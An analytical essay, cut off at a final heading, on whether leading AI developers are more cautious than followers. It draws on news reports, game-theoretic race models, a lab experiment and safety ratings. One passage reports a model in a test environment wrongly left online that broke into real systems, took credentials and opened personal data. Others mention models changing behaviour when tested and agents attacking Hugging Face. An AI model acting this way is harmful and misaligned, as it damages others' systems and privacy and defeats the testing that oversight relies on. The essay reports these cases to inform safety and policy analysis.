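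METR found that Anthropic now progresses about twice as fast as before, which roughly indicates how much speed a leading developer would lose without its own AI. Tech Trenches reports that the estimate covers well-specified tasks and ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's use of AI probably accounts for about 80% of the increase.

If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. In six weeks without AI help, Anthropic would make 7.2 weeks of progress at the old pace instead of 12, a loss of 4.8 weeks. If a follower would also work at 1.2 without AI, but its weaker models raise its pace only to 1.5, it would lose 1.8 weeks by going without AI help for the same six weeks. The loss also compounds, because delaying one model delays the help it would give in developing the next.

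The follower's numbers are invented, and METR's are uncertain. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than doing research on its own, and METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. A follower can also pay to use the leader's model once it is on sale, which would bring its pace closer to the leader's.

This gives a leader a reason to prefer withholding a model from customers to withholding it from its own researchers. Keeping a model off the market costs revenue, but the company's researchers can still use it, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, and rivals can't. Restricting the researchers' own use slows the company's progress, and few outsiders can check whether the company is doing it.

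Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. On METR's central estimate, a developer that did without AI entirely would lose about six days of progress over 14 days, and 24 to 36 days over the longer period. Anthropic could still use its older models, so it would probably lose less than that unless the new model is far better. The larger loss from the longer wait helps explain why a company would try the short wait alone but ask for a law before accepting the long one.

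Faster research also leaves less time for safety work. Suppose the next dangerous capability is 12 months away at the old pace and the safeguard takes eight months to build, so it is ready four months early. If research doubles in speed and safety work doesn't, the capability arrives after six months and the safeguard is two months late. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes Anthropic telling investors that its use of AI in research may make its models advance faster than its ability to make them safe. The company adds that models could pass on flaws to their successors in ways that are hard to detect.

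### Rivals that nobody can see

A leader deciding how long to wait has to guess how close its rivals are, because their best models may be unreleased. The weekend before Amodei announced the delay in November, rumours spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought they were overblown. A competitor deciding how fast to move that weekend had no good way to find out whether they were true.

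Suppose a leader thinks its closest rival is equally likely to be two, five or eight months behind. Four months of safety work would fit within the average lead of five months, but there is a one in three chance that the rival would catch up before the work was done. If being overtaken would be a disaster, the leader will plan as if it had two months, and will usually leave part of its lead unused.

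Rivals also can't easily see whether a developer is holding back. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date for its next training run or will see the day training begins. A competitor willing to match the delay has to take Anthropic's word that it happened.

Followers have to guess too, but each release by the leader gives them a target and a rough idea of how far behind they are. The leader learns about a follower's progress mostly when the follower releases something. Still, better information wouldn't always make a leader more careful. A leader that learned its rival was two weeks behind might drop safety work it had no time to finish. There is little direct evidence of how much this guessing has changed developers' decisions.

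### Failures without a precedent

The first company to build a more capable model has to judge its safety with tests designed for weaker ones. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Anthropic calls this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic also says models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training that people may notice only after release. The company says it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

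The prospectus describes an error in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that left the testing environment connected to the internet. Four models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. According to NDTV, one early model kept working on a task it could not complete, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system. It then obtained more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal data. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight.

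Only part of that failure was new. People have mistakenly left test machines online for decades, and a careful company could have caught the error whatever its position in the race. The less familiar part was a model that would spend many hours breaking into other people's systems to finish an impossible task. Testers had less reason to plan for this when models were weaker.

Unfamiliar dangers may not push a company to proceed. When the evidence is unclear, a company that needs proof of danger before it stops will carry on, while one that needs proof of safety before it continues will wait. Commercial pressure favours requiring proof of danger, because a company sees straight away what it loses by waiting, while the benefit is avoiding a disaster that might never have happened.

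### Success attracts competitors

A leader can also leave every developer with less time by showing how much money there is to make. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The New York Times reported the following month that Google's management had declared a "code red", and about ten weeks after the launch Google announced its chatbot Bard. Google already had a similar system, LaMDA, which it had been slow to offer to the public, so it was responding more to ChatGPT's popularity than to a capability it lacked.

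Three years later, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's*. OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents and encouraged staff to switch to improving ChatGPT. This is good evidence that a rival's success makes a company hurry, but not that hurrying made OpenAI cut safety work, because the paused projects were mostly commercial.

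Anthropic has had the same effect on others. Its quarterly revenue grew 30-fold in little more than a year, to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, helped by its programming tool, Claude Code. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that this growth "put a target on its back". Meta and Microsoft, two of its biggest customers, have been pushing their staff towards in-house tools, and daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival product, has risen ten-fold since early August.

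Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and Nolan reports that some of them accuse it of pushing the whole industry closer to AI that builds its own successors.

Both sides could be right, because a company can give up part of its lead several times and still speed up the industry overall. If competition from Anthropic makes every developer 10% faster, a danger that was 24 months away arrives after about 22, and the two lost months must be weighed against whatever Anthropic's research and example add to safety. The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody knows how fast OpenAI and Google would have gone without Anthropic.

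### Shorter testing

The clearest evidence that competition affects safety work comes from testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was then preparing to launch, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient and was balancing speed and thoroughness well.

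OpenAI was at or near the front in both cases. It finished GPT-4 before anyone else had a comparable model, and GPT-4 then led for about a year, but by 2025 several rivals were within months of OpenAI. This fits the view that developers have more time for testing when their lead is long. However, this compares only two models, and automated tests may account for some of the difference.

Developers have recently delayed releases as well as shortened testing. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back a new model in September 2026 after it did badly in safety evaluations. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release for months. These decisions show that test results can still stop a release. But we can't tell from them how many weeks testers usually get, and extra time is less useful if the model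 can detect that it is being tested.

### What a leader has to lose

The revenue a developer would lose by delaying also pays for safeguards. Anthropic said in September that safety work had received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July. In the prospectus, it calls such work "resource-intensive" and says that the returns are unclear and that safety competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. Still, 6% of a very large budget may be more than a smaller company's entire research budget.

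A leader also has a reputation to protect. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst lists ways a serious failure could hurt investors, including lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers.

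Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after Amodei announced the six-week delay, so investors clearly didn't treat it as a catastrophe, but the rise is only weak evidence that they reward caution. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that same day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. The prospectus had also already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

It is even less clear that customers punish developers for incidents. The ten-fold rise in Codex use began within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Astra's launch in September probably explains some of the rise. OpenAI may have lost some trust, but many programmers were still willing to use its product. The incident hurt OpenAI more by forcing it to pause training.

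An accident can still cost a company more than a delay would. Suppose a delay costs $2 billion and a serious accident would cost the company $100 billion. The delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than two percentage points. If the accident would also do $900 billion of damage to other people, the delay is worthwhile for society if it lowers the chance by more than 0.2 points. A company with a large market value has more to lose than a start-up with the same model, so it has more reason to be careful. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, and its own loss would be a small part of the harm from the disasters that Anthropic calls existential.

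### Which pressures come from leading

All competitors need to sell new models and pay for computing power, and all are uncertain about their rivals, although the leader has less information about them. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including staff at Meta, which was not in the lead, signed a petition for an international way to slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports their view that no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". An Anthropic executive used the same reasoning in February 2026 to explain the company's weaker safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes the executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that is behind may feel this pressure more strongly,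 since it has customers to win back.

Three other pressures come mainly from leading. The leader gives up the most progress when it stops using its best model in research, it encounters new failures before anyone has tested a safeguard against them, and its success does the most to attract money and rivals. A careful company that gave up first place would avoid most of these pressures, but it would still have to sell new models and pay for its chips.

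## What do formal models of races say about leaders and followers?

Whether a lead makes a developer safer depends partly on how its rivals respond. Game theorists model this by giving each competitor a goal and a few choices, then looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own. The models show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but they can't measure how dangerous AI is, and it takes experiments to find out whether people behave as the models assume. Different models reach different conclusions about the effect of a longer lead.

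### How much safety a lead pays for

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

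A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's win. At e = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can finish first only by choosing a level just below s − D. Overtaking is then worth about s − D to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower overtakes if

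s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e

so the leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't provoke the follower:

s = min(1, D/e)

This is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give for the case in which capabilities are public.

Capability and safety share a scale here, so D can be expressed as time. If a fully safe AI takes ten months longer to build than a reckless one, a three-month lead is D = 0.3. With e = 1, a leader with that lead does three months of safety work and has a 70% chance of disaster. A six-month lead reduces the chance to 40%. Halving enmity to e = 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the lead, because the leader can then do six months of safety work with only a three-month lead. The follower could still overtake the leader, but it would rather see a fairly safe rival win than win with a much less safe system of its own.

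In this model, a leader spends its whole lead on safety, and more than its lead when enmity is low, because delay hurts it only if it loses the race. A real company also loses sales and research speed while it waits, so the formula probably gives a best case for how much a lead can improve safety.

A leader with a small lead can do better by losing. With e = 0.5 and D = 0.1, the equilibrium level of safety is 0.2, which is also the value of the race to the leader. If the leader could bind itself to full safety, the follower would overtake with safety just under 0.9. The leader would get half of that, about 0.45, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to about 10%. But without a binding promise, the leader can win the race back by lowering its safety to slightly below 1. The follower then lowers its own in response, and they return step by step to 0.2, a process Armstrong and colleagues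 call a ratchet.

### What rivals know about each other

More information can make the race more dangerous. In one case of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, two teams have random capabilities between 0 and 2, and each considers losing the race as bad as a disaster (e = 1). The paper's formulas then give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

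A team that doesn't know either team's capability has little reason to cut safety. Cutting it from 1, where there is no risk of disaster, to 0.9 would raise the team's chance of winning by about five percentage points. But it would also add a 10% chance of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. When the teams know each other's capability, a pair that is far apart stays safe, while a pair that is nearly level cuts almost all its safety. Average safety falls, because the pairs that are far apart can't go above 1 to offset those cuts.

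In this model, risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. But it can be higher when each team knows only its own capability than when all capabilities are public (78% versus 67% with e = 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5).

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that public information about rivals' capabilities is, on balance, less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. The race in Armstrong and colleagues' model is as decisive as possible, since the team with the highest score always wins. The commercial AI race looks less decisive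 because customers can switch between companies within weeks, though a race to automate AI research might be more decisive than the commercial one.

Citing earlier work, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a competitor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability. A leader that can't see its rivals' unreleased models could easily make this mistake.

### Effort and early release

Economists modeled patent races long before anyone applied such models to AI. In Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), two firms compete to make a discovery that takes several stages, and a firm that works harder tends to finish a stage sooner. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows, because finishing the next stage then has a larger effect on who wins. A follower that falls far enough behind becomes discouraged, and the leader can ease off.

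Applied to AI, this suggests that a long lead slows the whole race and leaves more time for safety. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), comparing such models with their own in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, point out that the firms in a patent race have no disaster to fear. A follower is also less likely to be discouraged when it can catch up cheaply. Chinese developers have trailed American ones for years without giving up, partly because they can learn from the leader's models.

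Another group of models is about when companies release their AI systems. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two companies whose systems get better and safer the longer they work on them. The first to release gets more than half of the market, and the other gets the rest. Both would like to wait, but each fears that the other will release first.

In a simplified version that ignores the cost of waiting, a company that releases second has a finished model of quality 1 and earns 1 − f, while a company that releases first at quality x earns x × f. A company therefore prefers to go first once x exceeds (1 − f)/f, which is 0.67 when the first mover gets 60% of the market and 0.25 when it gets 80%. A bigger reward for being first leads companies to release worse models earlier. Qi's paper is an unreviewed draft marked "preliminary and incomplete", so only the direction of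 the result deserves much weight.

The companies in Qi's model start out even. If a company knew its rival would have nothing to release for six months, it would not have to race it to market during that time. A long lead should therefore weaken the pressure to release first, as long as the leader knows it has one.

### A follower that can still win

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the follower a better chance. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, at speeds that depend partly on luck. At any time, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely and win. Losing lowers a state's payoff by e, and a disaster lowers it by 1.

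When the two states are level, each has an even chance of reaching the safe version first, so waiting costs each of them e/2 on average. A state that deploys the weaker version now ends the race with probability q, but causes a disaster with probability δ (these cases are part of q). Deploying early is worthwhile if

q × e/2 > δ

If q is 10% and δ is 1%, the states wait as long as e is at most 0.2. Above that, each would rather take the 1% risk than leave the result to chance.

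A state that is one step behind has to use the most powerful version of its technology to get the same performance, and it understands that version less well. In one of the paper's examples, this raises the risk of disaster from 1% to 11% per attempt. If enmity is low, or the follower's technology rarely works, the follower waits, and the gap makes the race safer than a tie would be. If enmity is high and the technology works fairly well, the follower deploys despite the risk, because it will probably lose by waiting. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. In that case, the race becomes safer when the follower catches up.

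A longer lead therefore reduces risk if it leaves the follower with no real chance, but a moderate lead over a capable and hostile follower can be riskier than no lead. Chinese companies with competitive products a few months behind seem closer to the capable follower than to the one with no real chance. It is much harder to say whether enmity between the companies, or between their governments, is high enough to make a moderate lead riskier than no lead. Reducing enmity never raises the risk in this model.

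A leader that shares its safety research could also unintentionally raise the overall risk of disaster. With e at 0.3 and one state ahead, both states deploy their most powerful versions if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. If it is above about 20%, they wait, and use only the weaker version if the follower catches up. A discovery that reduced the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy their most powerful versions. On the paper's numbers, the overall chance of disaster would rise from about 4% to about 17%. This concern applies mainly to partial fixes, because larger improvements do eventually make the race safer.

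The leader may have something better to offer in a deal with the follower. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for coming first is large, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow.

### A leader that can slow down and speed up

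Companies can revise their safety decisions over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Knowledge of how to keep AI safe advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. When the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate a with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate b with its rival's.

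The outcome depends on λ, roughly the risk of disaster per unit of time while racing. If both firms slow from full speed to speed g, each gives up growth worth (1 − g)(a − b). If only one slows, it gives up (1 − g)a, because its rival keeps growing. This produces three cases:

| Risk from racing | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing only |
| λ between the two values | Either racing or slowing down together |
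| λ above (1 − g)a | Slowing down together, but not endless racing |

With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Above 1, a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races.

One of the paper's examples has λ = 0.9, in the middle range. The leader has reached the limit of what is known to be safe, and the follower is 0.1 behind, the distance a firm covers in 0.1 units of time at full speed. Racing is worth a total of 0.345 to the leader for each unit of its current profit. Slowing down is worth 0.340 if the follower catches up and keeps racing, and the same formulas give 0.370 if the follower catches up and then slows down too. The leader's best choice therefore depends on whether it expects the follower to slow down after catching up.

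In this model, a longer lead makes slowing down less attractive. The follower always races until it catches up, so a bigger gap means the leader has to hold back alone for longer. If the follower is 0.5 behind instead of 0.1, slowing down is worth only 0.337 even when the leader can trust the follower to stop later, so the leader prefers to keep racing, at least for a while.

This is the opposite of the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a longer lead lets the leader be safer. The results differ partly because safety knowledge in Fudenberg and Koh's model advances at the same speed however far ahead the leader is. A long lead would be worth more if being ahead helped the leader do better safety research, as people who favour leading argue. The firms in the model also care only about their profits, and the result would be less gloomy if they cared about the harm to everyone else.

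Secrecy also has a different effect here. A firm that can keep a new model hidden for some time can break an agreement to slow down and build a lead before its rival responds. When λ is in the middle range, an agreement can survive only if this hidden period is short. With a constant risk of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, the limit is about 0.6 units of time, long enough for a cheating firm to gain 0.3 in capability. When λ is below the middle range, no agreement lasts even with very little secrecy, and when it is above, agreements can last however long models stay hidden.

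In Armstrong and colleagues' model, ignorance reduces risk because each team chooses only once and has no agreement with the others to verify. AI companies make new decisions every few months and watch each other's releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to their situation. If so, joint restraint is harder because companies have new models for months before releasing them.

### The number of developers

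A leader's position also depends on how many rivals it has. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, spreading the same total resources over more companies increases both the share spent on speed and the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives. Beyond a critical number of companies, each keeps racing even though it expects to be worse off if it succeeds, because losing would be even worse.

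In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra team can be dangerous even if it never wins. With public capabilities between 0 and 2 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%. The winner's safety depends on its lead over the second-best team, and that lead is likely to be smaller when there are more teams. A careful leader can therefore lose its room for safety when a new company enters close behind it.

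### The contest and the shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI development. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Each uses 5% for safety and the rest to serve customers.

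Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so in Gan's main case an extra month of delay reduces the total danger. Each company compares that reduction with what it would lose by waiting. Gan calls the reduction needed to justify the delay a hurdle.

If a common rule makes all three companies wait together, they lose only the interest on later profits, 0.25% a month. A company deciding alone causes a third of the danger, so it counts only a third of the reduction. It therefore needs three times as much, or 0.75%, before it will wait. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Finally, waiting alone lowers the company's chance of winning the commercial prize. With N companies, an interest rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of what is at stake, and κ for how strongly a head start affects the odds, the hurdle becomes

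N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month

This is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule, and most of it comes from the contest for the prize. At κ = 0.075, a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level. The companies still race even though the prize is far from winner-take-all.

| | Share of computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
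|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize, but each company still decides alone | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One company at 0.06%, the others free to respond | 35% for the others | About 20 months for the others | 57% |

Gan also gives a 4.1% chance of catastrophe under a common rule, but that assumes the companies raise safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25%. If they make the same change while racing, the chance is 53.6%. Some of the benefit is lost because the companies respond to the lower danger by racing harder. This is also why Gan expects the White House Accord, which covers safety audits but not speed, to do little to slow them.

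The last row of the table is the most relevant to a company considering slowing down alone. In it, the company stops almost all its capability research, and the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. Risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Most of this fall comes from the company's own research no longer adding to the danger. If the others hadn't slowed at all, the risk would have been about 61%. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that the others finish after about 20 months instead of 18.

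Gan finds that when a company restrains itself slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a company's value and speed up if it is small. Gan's main case is exactly on the boundary between the two.

Gan also considers companies that publish every capability finding immediately. No company can then get ahead, and they all slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In this model, companies hurry because they hope to gain a lead, so removing that hope works nearly as well as regulation. Real publication would be slower and less complete, and it would help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

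All these numbers are illustrative, and the model does not predict an 18-month takeoff. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. If the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers it to 3.8%, but the contest accounts for 44% of the difference instead of 65%. (These shares are averages, because the result depends on whether one removes the contest or the hazard externality first.) If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes racing companies spend half their computing power on research.

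More importantly for the question of leading, Gan's three companies start level with equal computing power, and each never changes its research share. The model therefore measures how hard the contest pushes companies, not the effect of being ahead. A company four months ahead might slow down for three months and still finish first, but the company that holds back in the last row has no lead and can't change its speed later. Gan lists leads that rivals can observe among the things that could change the results.

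### How the answers compare

The models disagree mainly about what a leader can do with its time and whether a follower can still win.

| Model | What a longer lead does | Assumption responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Makes the leader safer, up to D = e | Delay costs the leader nothing unless it loses |
| Harris and Vickers | Reduces both sides' effort | Followers become discouraged, and there is no disaster |
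| Qi | Not modelled, but a bigger reward for being first brings earlier release | Both companies start level and fear being second |
| Stafford and colleagues | Lowers risk if the follower gives up, raises it if the follower gambles | A follower can win from behind with a riskier version |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Makes slowing down less attractive to the leader | The follower races until it catches up, and a lead doesn't speed up safety research |
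| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Not the subject, but more companies mean more speed and more risk | Companies divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety |
| Gan | Not modelled | All companies are identical and keep a constant research share |

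## Do those who are ahead take fewer risks than those behind?

Some formal models predict that a leader will be more careful as its lead grows, while a follower may take risks to catch up. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. The predictions they registered before collecting data failed. Their findings about race position come from later exploratory analyses, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

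### The race game

The experiment paired people recruited online, and each played a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. An Unsafe move also earned 1.4 units more than a Safe one in that round, whatever the rival did.

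At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback. Losers never suffered one. The players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk.

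Fernández Domingos and Han expected fewer Unsafe moves with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured before the race by a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, but it did not. They added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for the players' backgrounds. The groups also played at different times, and 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

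### Being ahead and playing safe

The exploratory regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onwards. They estimate how the odds of an Unsafe move change with the gap between the players and with their previous moves.

After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further ahead multiplies the odds of an Unsafe move by 0.74 (coefficient −0.296). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it 43% of the time. If position made no difference, an effect at least this large would appear by chance just under 5% of the time (p = 0.048). The effect is significant only when the analysis controls for the player's first move. Without that control, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113).

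The effect of a lead is different for players who have just played Unsafe. Their coefficient is higher by 0.466 (p = 0.011), enough to turn the effect positive. Adding up the coefficients for each combination of previous moves gives the following:

| Previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead | Chance of Unsafe, if 50% when level |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
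| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

The paper's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. The paper does not test whether the positive totals in the last two rows differ from zero, but those totals give no sign that players who are still taking risks take fewer when they are ahead. When the regression uses a single coefficient for all four situations, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play, though not significantly at the 5% level.

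The rules of the game explain some of this. Both players make the same number of moves, so the only way to get ahead is to play Unsafe more often than the rival. A lead of one step means two extra Unsafe moves. Fernández Domingos and Han report that winners tended to play Unsafe more often than losers, but an outright winner must have done so, so this pattern can't show how a lead affects people. The players who were ahead and had just played Safe had taken risks earlier and then eased off. They may have been more cautious all along, in which case the −0.296 partly reflects their temperament.

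It can also make sense for a leader to take fewer risks. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each Unsafe move adds 10 percentage points to the winner's chance of losing a little over 100 units. A player who is sure to win therefore loses more than 10 units on average for an immediate gain of 1.4. A player who is sure to lose can take the 1.4 units at no risk.

The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than race position did. When the players were level and one had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by a factor of about 1.8. This fits experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which people often copy the other player's last move. However, the pattern may partly reflect differences between pairs, with some taking more risks than others throughout. In a model that allows for such differences, the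 coefficient for the rival's last move falls from 0.607 to 0.282 and is no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.057).

### From players to companies

The biggest difference between the game and the AI industry may be how competitors get ahead. A company can lead because it has more chips, better researchers or a good idea, without skipping any safety work. Nobody in the experiment could get ahead that way, so we can't learn from it whether such a company would become more careful.

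A setback in the game also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Most of the harm from a serious AI accident would fall on other people, so a leading company has less reason to be cautious than a player who could lose the whole prize. Players knew exactly how far ahead they were, which AI companies usually don't, and they made their decisions alone, for a bonus of at most £5. A company has a board, safety staff and written policies that might slow a risky decision, but it also has investors and bills to pay, which might push it to go ahead.

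There is more evidence that competitors who are behind gamble. Fernández Domingos and Han review tournament experiments in which participants often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning, or when most of the reward went to the winner. They add that the effect depends on the rules of the contest, on gender and on whether people had won or lost before. But Genakos and Pagliero (2012) found that professional weightlifters just behind the leaders took more risk than both the leaders and those near the bottom.

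In many of these contests, gambling means choosing an option with a wider spread of results. A weightlifter who attempts a heavier weight may fail and finish lower, but doesn't injure the other competitors. The studies are therefore better evidence that followers will try risky strategies than that they will put other people at risk.

### Ratings of real companies

Outside groups rate AI companies' safety practices, so one can check whether the leading companies do better. The most recent broad rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on the US scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The institute also funded research by Han on AI races.

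| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | C− | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | No |
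| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies usually at the capability frontier, have an average safety score of 2.3, while the other six average 0.75. If safety scores were unrelated to capability, these three would have a 1 in 84 chance of taking the top three places. They also led the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, but this is only weak additional evidence because that edition rated mostly the same companies by mostly the same indicators.

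Capability and safety scores match less closely within each group. Anthropic and OpenAI had models of similar ability in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index and was three points behind it on another. A lead therefore can't explain much of the difference between the two companies' safety scores.

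SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only the companies' published safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will handle severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

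SaferAI's ratings from July 2025 follow the capability ranking less closely. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Google DeepMind had one of the best models at the time and Meta did not, yet Meta scored slightly higher. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it grades safety frameworks, so the two organisations' ratings are not fully independent.

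### Disclosure and behaviour

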